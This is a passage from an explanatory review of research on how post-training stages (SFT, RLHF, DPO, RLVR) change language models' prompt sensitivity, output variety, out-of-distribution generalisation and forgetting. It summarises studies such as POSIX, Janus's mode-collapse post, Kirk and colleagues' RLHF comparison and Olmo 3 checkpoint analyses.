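| MMLU, template | 1.12 → 0.809 | 1.106 → 1.048 | 1.222 → 1.464 | 1.672 → 1.499 |
| MMLU, paraphrase | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.189 → 0.831 |
| Alpaca, spelling | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.355 → 0.646 |
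| Alpaca, template | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.369 → 0.192 |
| Alpaca, paraphrase | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

Tuned models were usually less sensitive than base models to a change of template. Their template scores were lower in three of the four pairs on both MMLU and Alpaca, and in the fourth Alpaca pair the scores were level. But the tuned models were more sensitive to paraphrases and spelling errors in every Alpaca comparison. The largest rise was for Llama-2-7B, whose paraphrase score went from 0.252 to 0.66. Over a 30-token response, these scores correspond to a change in the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 1,900 for the base model and about 400 million for the chat model. The paraphrase score for Llama-2-13B rose similarly, from 0.225 to 0.592.

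The result for templates doesn't hold on the harder questions in BIG-Bench Hard. Chatterjee and colleagues varied only the template there, and tuning raised the score in four of five pairs. The exception was Mistral, whose score fell from 0.966 to 0.542, although on MMLU it was the only model whose template score rose.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning of the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" included "What is your level of expertise on Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?". A helpful assistant might answer the first with a sentence about itself and the second with an account of the religion. Tuning trains a model to respond to such differences, and POSIX counts the resulting difference in answers as sensitivity.

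The prompt format may also have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. The templates in the paper's appendix are plain text, such as "Q:" and "A:" on separate lines, and the paper doesn't describe wrapping them in each model's chat template. If they weren't wrapped, every prompt variant was unlike the tuned models' post-training data. Repeating the comparison in both formats, as Shapira and colleagues did, would show how much this matters.

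Chatterjee and colleagues note that their tuned models had both instruction tuning and preference training. To test instruction tuning alone, they fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B base models on FLAN, a large collection of instruction data. On paraphrased Alpaca requests, the FLAN version of Llama-2 had a sensitivity score of 0.267, barely above the base model's and far below the chat model's. But on spelling errors, both FLAN models were more sensitive than the official tuned versions. FLAN also differs from the official tuning data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of preference training.

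### Does the index rise because probabilities are more concentrated?

Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer responses, and this alone can change a POSIX score. Suppose tuning does nothing except sharpen a model's probabilities, raising each one to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1. This is the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.25. For a choice between two one-token answers, A and B, the effect depends on whether the prompts agree:

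| | Score before sharpening | Score after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt gives A 60%, the other gives B 60% | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| One prompt gives A 80%, the other gives A 90% | 0.12 | 0.004 |

In both rows, sharpening leaves each prompt's most probable answer unchanged, so a user who always takes that answer would see no difference. But sharpening quadruples the score when the most probable answer differs between prompts, and reduces it almost to zero when the answer is the same.

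Tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities changes the ratios used in the index. Chatterjee and colleagues say these ratios make the index independent of the probabilities' scale, which is true if tuning instead multiplies them all by a constant.

This could account for much of the pattern in the results. Two paraphrases of an open-ended request rarely produce the same 30 tokens, so concentration should raise the score. A new template doesn't change the request, and a tuned model may write the same text each time, which would lower the score. Multiple-choice paraphrases fall in between, because the model often but not always picks the same letter.

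A higher score can still reflect a difference that users notice. In the first row, the original model outputs A 60% of the time with one prompt and 40% with the other. After sharpening, the figures are 84% and 16%. The index doesn't show whether tuning has also made the model's preference between A and B depend more on the wording. Researchers could check by adjusting the temperature until the base and tuned models' outputs were equally concentrated, then comparing the models' scores.

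### Paraphrased trivia questions

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B with a measure that takes account of meaning. They wrote several paraphrases of each question, sampled answers to all of them, and represented the answers as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The total variance of the points splits into two parts:

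$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{between}} + U_{\text{within}}$$

One measure of prompt sensitivity splits the variance in a model's answers into two parts. The first is the variance of the average answer from one paraphrase of a prompt to the next, and the second is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase. The measure is the first part's share of the total. Some of this share is sampling noise, so it is compared with a baseline for a model that ignores the phrasing.

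With 12 answers per question, the results were as follows:

| Paraphrases × answers each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base → chat | Natural Questions, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% → 38.0% | 25.5% → 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% → 40.7% | 32.0% → 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% → 46.3% | 40.3% → 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% → 53.5% | 53.4% → 54.6% |

The chat model's share was higher in all eight comparisons. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to particular sequences of words.

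Concentration is a problem for this measure too, because the share depends on how much answers to the same paraphrase vary. If the variance between paraphrases is 0.1 and the variance within them is 0.3, the share is 25%. A model that gave more uniform answers to each paraphrase might halve the variance within them to 0.15. Its share would rise to 40%, even though its answers differed no more from one paraphrase to the next.

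To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues also add a small constant to the between part of the formula and twice that constant to the total. As a result, a model that gives the identical answer to every version of a question has a share of 50%, when one would expect zero. A chat model that gave identical answers more often than its base model would look more sensitive where typical shares are well below 50%, and about equally sensitive where they are near 50%. The gap between the two models did shrink, from 4.0 and 6.6 points with two paraphrases to 0.7 and 1.2 with six. A real difference might also shrink, since averages of two answers are noisier than averages of six, but probably not to less than a fifth of its size.

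In the same experiment, Cox and colleagues tested how well the variance among 12 answers separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Spreading the answers over six paraphrases of a question instead of one raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model's scores started higher and rose by less than a point. Rewording the questions evidently revealed some of the chat model's uncertainty that repeating them word for word had hidden.

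### Fifty open models

In the largest comparison, however, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found that nearly all the tuned ones were less sensitive than their base models (*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*). Their main tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC (school science questions), with five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and colons.

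Their method looks at how a model combines the words of a question. It starts by hiding some of the words and recording how strongly the model favours the correct answer, as the logarithm of the odds. After doing this for every possible selection of words, it calculates how much each group of words contributes jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups contribute. For two words, this interaction is

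$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the log-odds of the correct answer with only those words visible. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean a beginner, which neither means alone, so a model that knows the idiom should show a strong interaction between them.

Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions so that the strongest has a size of 1, and keep those above 0.1 under at least one of two templates. If an interaction has the value $a$ under one template and $b$ under the other, its instability is

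$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

This is 0 if the value stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. A model's score is the average over interactions, pairs of templates and questions.

In one of their examples, the model must pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model from the correct answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.608, an instability of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, an instability of 2. The model still connected laying with eggs but no longer used the negation in the same way.

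Across the 50 models, scores ranged from 1.268 to 1.752, which is high on a scale that ends at 2. If every interaction kept its sign, it would take a sevenfold change in each to produce a score of 1.5. The table shows some of the pairs on ARC:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 |
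| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.555 | 1.425 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.699 | 1.587 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |

The tuned model scored lower in 14 of the 15 pairs, all except OLMoE. Larger models and worked examples in the prompt were also associated with lower scores, while mixture-of-experts models tended to score higher. Most of the improvement came from interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were about as unstable after tuning as before.

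Simple sharpening is a weaker explanation for these results than it would be for a POSIX score. If tuning multiplied all the log-odds by four, every interaction would also grow fourfold, and the rescaling would cancel the change.

But the measure only indirectly reflects what a user sees. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of a model's strong interactions were unstable even when it gave the same answer under both templates. The scores do correlate with how consistently models answer.

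The results also depend on the choice of measure. Qin and colleagues compared the internal states of the final layer under different templates. By cosine similarity, a common measure, the base model was more stable in 8 of 15 pairs. They treat the lack of a clear trend as a weakness of the measure, partly because the result conflicts with the view that tuned models are more robust. This reasoning is nearly circular when the question is whether tuned models are more robust.

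Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning with the improvement, suggesting that examples of instructions and responses teach a model what the parts of a template are for, so it can concentrate on the question. This is plausible, but they compare base models with finished instruct and chat models, many of which have also had preference training, so their evidence only supports a claim about post-training as a whole. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that models given only conventional instruction tuning often had higher POSIX scores (greater prompt sensitivity) than their base models. For Llama-3-8B, this happened on every dataset tested.

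### Where tuned models are more brittle

Tuning does not usually make models more sensitive to small changes in the format of multiple-choice questions. Qin and colleagues found that the tuned model was less sensitive than its base model in almost every pair, and the POSIX scores on MMLU show the same in three of the four pairs. Both studies seem to have used plain-text prompts, which should have favoured the base models. The results on BIG-Bench Hard are a reason not to extend this finding to all tasks with short answers.

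The claim has more support for paraphrased and misspelled open-ended requests. Sensitivity rose in all four POSIX pairs, and the paraphrase score more than doubled for Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. This means the model's exact words depended more on the user's exact words. Tuned models often build their first sentence from the question, as Tülu did when asked about the president in 2006, so rewording the question changes the wording of that sentence but not its content. It is uncertain whether the facts and advice in the responses also vary more.

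Qin and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, and their result conflicts with that of POSIX. They took prompts from Dolly-15k, a dataset of instructions written by people, then paraphrased them and reordered the parts of each prompt. Tuned models were again less sensitive. Both results could be right, because Qin and colleagues measured the probability of a correct token, whereas POSIX is based on the whole text that the model wrote. A tuned model could identify the right content more reliably and still vary its phrasing more.

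### Worked examples steady both kinds of model

Adding a single worked example to the prompt reduces sensitivity in nearly every test. These are the POSIX scores on MMLU with and without one:

| Model | Template, no example | Template, one example | Paraphrase, no example | Paraphrase, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.120 | 0.513 | 0.160 | 0.035 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.809 | 0.357 | 0.135 | 0.064 |
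| Mistral-7B | 1.222 | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.464 | 1.387 | 0.126 | 0.085 |

The example usually helped the base model more. It cut the template score by 84% for Mistral's base version but by only 5% for the tuned version. On paraphrases, Llama-2's chat model was steadier than its base model without an example but less steady with one. Second and third examples added little, and Qin and colleagues also found that the first example usually produced the largest drop.

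A base model has to infer from the text what kind of answer should come next, and one example provides most of that information. A tuned model is already trained to answer, so it has less consistency to gain from an example. Munjal and colleagues found that examples improved accuracy more in tuned models than in base models, but a model can become more accurate without becoming more consistent.

This makes it harder to say in general whether base or chat models are more brittle. Base models are most erratic when the prompt contains no examples, but people who use base models normally include them. The fairest comparison for everyday use might be between a base model with examples and a chat model without them. In that comparison, Llama-2's base version is steadier on MMLU across both templates (0.513 against 0.809) and paraphrases (0.035 against 0.135).

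### Further training on a single task

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models' sensitivity to instructions before and after fine-tuning, and found that the change can depend on details of training and scoring. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how post-training affects a base model.

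Choi trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the tests used ten paraphrases of it. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores, each a ranking quality between 0 and 1. Like the spread of accuracy, this measures variation across prompts, but it uses all the prompts rather than just the best and worst.

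| Model | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models' scores vary much less between instructions, partly because the models improved with every instruction, and most with those that had given the lowest scores. After training with the short instruction, the 1.7B model's lowest score rose from 0.20 to about 0.48, while its highest rose only from 0.48 to 0.55.

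The 8B model was steady from the start, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two training instructions was reliable and had the same direction in all three training runs. Choi found a similar but unreliable difference in Gemma-2-9B and none in Mistral-7B. The wording of the training data can therefore affect how at least some models later handle other wordings.

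On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the scoring method changed the conclusion. When Qwen3-8B wrote its answer, fine-tuning seemed to raise the standard deviation from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or rose slightly to 0.0138. Formatting errors can't explain the discrepancy, because more than 99.8% of the written answers were valid. Differences this small are poor evidence that tuning makes a model either more or less brittle.

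### Tone and the finished products

*Promptception* (2025), which tested models that process images as well as text, reports that proprietary models are considerably more sensitive to phrasing than open ones. It attributes this to more extensive instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which train the proprietary models to respond to small differences in what the user asks. The explanation fits the critics' claim, but the two groups also differ in size, architecture and training data. Without the base versions of the proprietary models, there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from post-training.

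The relevant experiments with base models, by Chatterjee, Cox, Qin and their colleagues, varied the spelling, layout and wording of prompts but not their politeness, formality or dialect, so the results may not apply to tone. Spelling errors are the closest substitute, since careless typing also gives clues about who is writing and how. On Alpaca, tuning raised sensitivity to spelling errors in all four pairs of base and tuned models, by 8% for Mistral and by 50% to 82% for the others.

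In theory, post-training could make a model either more or less sensitive to tone. A base model can be expected to react to tone, because on the web a carelessly written question is more likely to get a careless answer. Training on good responses to badly written requests should weaken that link. But labellers may also prefer replies that match the formality of the user's message, and rewarding that preference would make the tuned model's style follow the user's more closely. A useful experiment would give the base and tuned versions of a model the same questions in several tones, and score correctness separately from style.

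## Whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is responsible

Most studies of prompt sensitivity compared a base model with a finished chat model, so they can't show which stage of post-training caused the differences. The forum post that popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models described a model that OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning, although critics tend to blame RLHF.

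### The mistaken case against RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, when asked whether bugs are real, nearly always responded that there is no one answer. It also often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. The older base model davinci gave varied responses to the same question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

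A lower effective temperature would not fully explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became usefully varied. Janus also changed sentences in the middle of the response about bugs. The text that followed reflected each change but usually returned to almost the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide.

The collapse depended partly on the prompt's format. It was very likely with questions and instructions, which resemble the tuning data. With a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did, but the same code inside a chat worked much less well. The model could therefore still produce varied numbers with some prompts.

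The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and added a correction. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used SFT on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, explained that these responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If any of the previously trained models had been through RLHF, SFT could have passed their behaviour on to this model, so RLHF may still be partly responsible.

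Janus also described two models that did collapse under reinforcement learning. One, which OpenAI had trained against a reward model for summaries, wrote its summaries in a fixed template, with the same misspellings each time. According to an anecdote from Paul Christiano, the other was rewarded for positive text and learned to end every story at a wedding party. OpenAI had optimised both far too strongly, so they show the effects of excessive training.

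In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, compared three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 with SFT, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. They measured entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly and zero when it puts all of it on one option. The RLHF model did not show the bias toward 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The researchers also reproduced an odd ending from one of Janus's stories, in which the narrator kept walking out early. They got it from davinci in six of ten attempts, though at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output more repetitive.

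They suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, because its KL penalty limits how far entropy can change. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. But the penalty can't restore variety that SFT has already removed.

One commenter objected that entropy at a single token misses repetition over a whole text. A model could be uncertain about each word and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter suggested comparing complete responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of the researchers had tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar responses far apart. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much more limited than text-davinci-002 at poetry.

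The objection is sound, because a random number tests only a token or two. The comparison shows that a model can fixate on one number without RLHF, but not that SFT is generally worse. The order was reversed in the Tülu models, where the version with only SFT produced the most evenly distributed random numbers.

### RLHF and SFT on new inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages by training models themselves. For summarisation, they applied SFT to the base LLaMA 7B model, using about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. To test the models on unfamiliar inputs, they asked for summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

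The instruction-following experiments used existing SFT and RLHF models, also based on LLaMA 7B, and two unfamiliar test sets. AlpacaEval collects requests from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, the harder set, contains requests with several steps that often build on each other. In both tasks, GPT-4 judged whether a model's response was better than a reference answer.

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, but its score did not always fall less on unfamiliar inputs. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, as did moving from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. On Sequential Instructions, the RLHF model's score fell much less than the SFT model's. In direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. In smaller experiments with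 OPT, an older family of base models, RLHF also scored higher than SFT on summarisation at the largest model size.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1 and comparing their wording, their meaning (with embeddings) and their logic (how often one sentence contradicts another). The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but there was no meaningful difference in logic. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike.

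Reinforcement learning evidently contributed to that last result, because the reward model alone can't explain it. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. With the same reward model and no further training, best-of-16 produced summaries of different posts that were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's.

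A stronger KL penalty, which should in theory preserve variety, made the summaries worse and less varied. Yue and colleagues also found that a KL penalty lowered pass@128, contrary to the theory.

The RLHF model did better than the SFT model on news articles and multi-step instructions, which contradicts the simple claim that RLHF makes models worse out of distribution. On this evidence, the drawback of RLHF is that it makes a model's outputs less varied.

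But the critics compare chat models with base models, a comparison Kirk and colleagues did not make. Suppose a base model solves 60% of problems of an unusual kind, SFT reduces this to 40%, and RLHF brings it back to 50%. RLHF has improved on SFT, but the finished model is still worse than the base model at these problems.

The test inputs were also unfamiliar only compared with the fine-tuning data. News articles are common in pretraining data, and a request with several steps is still a request to an assistant. None of the inputs resembled an unfinished short story or a page of server logs, where the critics expect the most problems.

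The SFT examples for the instruction-following models contained responses by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so the SFT model had learned to imitate an RLHF model. This could be why Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and RLHF versions at following instructions. They suggest instead that their measures work poorly on long responses.

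### Accuracy that peaks during SFT

SFT can improve a skill and then damage it. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-7B throughout SFT and then RLVR, which involved no human feedback.

In the main task, the model combines four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version. Given the cards 1, 3, king and 6, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is right under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is right under the new one. In the other tasks, models trained to navigate by compass directions had to use left and right, and models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to compute a determinant.

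Accuracy on the unfamiliar problems rose and then fell during SFT. Accuracy on familiar problems kept improving, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the decline. The table gives the checkpoint numbers for the peak and for the start of reinforcement learning.

| Task | Llama, peak | Llama, start of RL | Qwen, peak | Qwen, start of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 140 | 1,100 | 120 | 800 |
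| Navigation | 45 | 60 | 95 | 100 |
| Matrices | 50 | 140 | 650 | 800 |

On the card game, the models' performance peaked in the first sixth of SFT. Qwen's performance on the other two tasks peaked near the end, so the paper's general claim that performance peaks early is too broad.

Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the peak that SFT had reached. It also had to start at the right time, which for Llama on the card game meant from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures, with roughly 40% to 80% of attempts succeeding. When they applied it directly to a base model, training hardly converged because the model rarely followed the required format.

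They attribute the recovery partly to problems with several right answers. For example, the four cards above also allow 1 × 10 × 3 − 6. If the SFT example uses the other formula, SFT makes this one less probable even though it is correct, whereas a checking program rewards both.

This is good evidence that prolonged SFT can harm performance on a changed task, but the lost accuracy was mostly accuracy that SFT had produced. At checkpoint 10, one model solved none of the unfamiliar card problems and made format errors in about 80% of its steps. By checkpoint 100, it solved 17%. The later decline therefore doesn't show that the base model was better. Some of the errors also came from models still counting face cards as 10 after the rule had changed. The task-inference account predicts this kind of error, in which a model can do the arithmetic but applies it to the wrong task.

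### How much each method forgets

Comparing forgetting fairly requires SFT and reinforcement learning to perform equally well on the new task, because a model that learns less of the new task may also forget less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many different settings. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on six benchmarks of existing abilities. The SFT models lost more, especially after training on mathematics.

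Forgetting closely followed the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, which Shenfeld and colleagues could train to completion.

The classifier also illustrates why the methods differ. Its task was to name any digit with the same parity as the handwritten one it was shown. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the original model gives 60% to 4, 19% to 8, 1% to 2 and 20% to odd digits. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the new probabilities are 75%, 23.75% and 1.25%. The KL divergence from the original model, calculated as in the RLHF objective, is only 0.22. SFT labels that always name 2 are just as correct, but matching them requires a divergence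 of 4.6. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closer to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives.

SFT can also keep a model close to the original if it has the right data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on correct labels that required the smallest possible change, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Methods that trained on the model's own current responses caused less forgetting than those that used responses from elsewhere, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

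Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen instruct models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow precise instructions. SFT on correct responses the model had written before training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but having the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

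Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain how reinforcement learning can preserve old skills even though it can strongly concentrate a model's probability on a few responses. They represented the old skill and the new one as separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the model had a peak for each skill, minimizing reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact. Minimizing forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, took probability from the old peak. When the model had only one peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. A model can therefore retain its other skills while its answers to any one kind of prompt become less varied, so low forgetting is not evidence against mode collapse.

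Later papers mostly agree that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a science task faster but disrupted more of its existing circuits, although KL divergence didn't fully predict the damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on distilled Qwen models caused negligible forgetting of how to follow instructions. The general claim is still disputed, as the title of *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) indicates.

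*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found much less difference between the methods in finished public models. The researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide such losses, since a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others keeps the same score. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, instruction tuning improved mathematics and caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge. Reasoning training from base models caused similar forgetting and larger gains. SFT and reinforcement learning behaved so similarly that the researchers reported them together.

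Unlike the controlled experiments, this study includes base models, which received worked examples to teach them the answer format. But the public models differ in how much training they had and on what data, which could hide a difference between the methods. The counts of forgotten answers may also be too high because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. If a model answered every question on a four-option test correctly four times in five, comparing two of its runs would count 16% of the answers as forgotten, even though the model had not changed. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would remove only about 1.3 of those 16 percentage points.

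The experiments by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues started with models that had already been post-trained, and the rewards came from checking answers. These experiments are good evidence about adding a skill to a chat model. RLHF instead uses a learned reward model, which the language model can exploit, so the language model may drift further from its starting point than it did in these experiments.

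### Where variety disappears in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after each post-training stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can measure each stage separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of these 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested opinions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning.

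Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct line learns from direct answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR to the base model. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety remaining |
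|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety, which contradicts the idea that variety disappears mainly during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the size of the drop to the narrow SFT data. However, one of the two models that supplied the training examples was DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning. SFT may again have copied a narrowness that reinforcement learning first produced in another model.

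The order of the stages also affects the figures, because DPO can remove only the variety that SFT has left. DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line. The Instruct line's SFT figure is also harder to interpret, because that training started from the Think SFT model, whose variety had already fallen to 38%. Training on the Instruct data then raised it to 62%, so SFT can also restore variety.

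RL-Zero's 93% figure for variety is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety than it looks. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that changed accuracy so little would probably not change variety much either. In the Instruct line, a single stage of RLVR removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

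Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone and found that narrowing among these accounted for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In story writing, where no answer is wrong, the finished models kept less than 40% of the base model's variety, although an automated judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

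The Think models' written reasoning didn't cause the collapse directly, since suppressing it made the models less accurate without making their answers more varied. The chat template is harder to rule out as a cause in comparisons of this kind. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a similar study of OLMo 2, gives the base model plain prompts and every later checkpoint its own chat template, so a fall in variety at the SFT stage could come from the training, the template or both.

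### Which effects belong to which stage

SFT can narrow the range of a model's responses without any reinforcement learning in the same training run, and it caused most of the narrowing in Olmo's Think line. It also tends to make a model forget more than RLVR does when both teach the same skill. Both effects depend heavily on whose responses the model imitates, so they aren't inherent in imitation. To find out how much of SFT's effect comes from imitating RLHF models, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with responses written by people and the other with responses from an RLHF model.

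The evidence that preference training is responsible is strongest for the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues trained their RLHF model from the same SFT model they compared it with, so the SFT data can't explain the difference in variety. The Tülu models also became much more predictable at hide and seek after DPO than after SFT alone. There is no comparable evidence that RLHF reduces accuracy on unfamiliar problems, and in the closest test, RLHF did better than SFT.

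It is still unclear how RLHF affects the abilities a base model had before SFT. Running RLHF directly on a base model would isolate its effect, but Jin and colleagues' failed attempt with RLVR suggests that this may not work without some SFT first. A more practical experiment would test the base, SFT and RLHF versions of one model on the same unfamiliar tasks, presented both as plain text and in the chat template. Kirk and colleagues' study leaves out the base model, and most of the larger comparisons of base and chat models leave out the checkpoint between SFT and RLHF.

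## Methods that preserve or recover base-model abilities

Developers have tried to limit the loss of abilities in post-training since the first RLHF assistants. Some methods change the training, while others change only the prompt. If a prompt brings back an ability, post-training had only hidden it, but a method that changes the parameters could have protected the ability, restored it or taught it again.

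### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI found that RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks compared with the base model, GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). These included SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage; and a French-to-English translation test. The losses were especially clear when the prompt contained worked examples.

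Their solution was to keep training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The combined objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first term is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the second term, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term rises as the model gives that passage a higher probability. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every response during reinforcement learning. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

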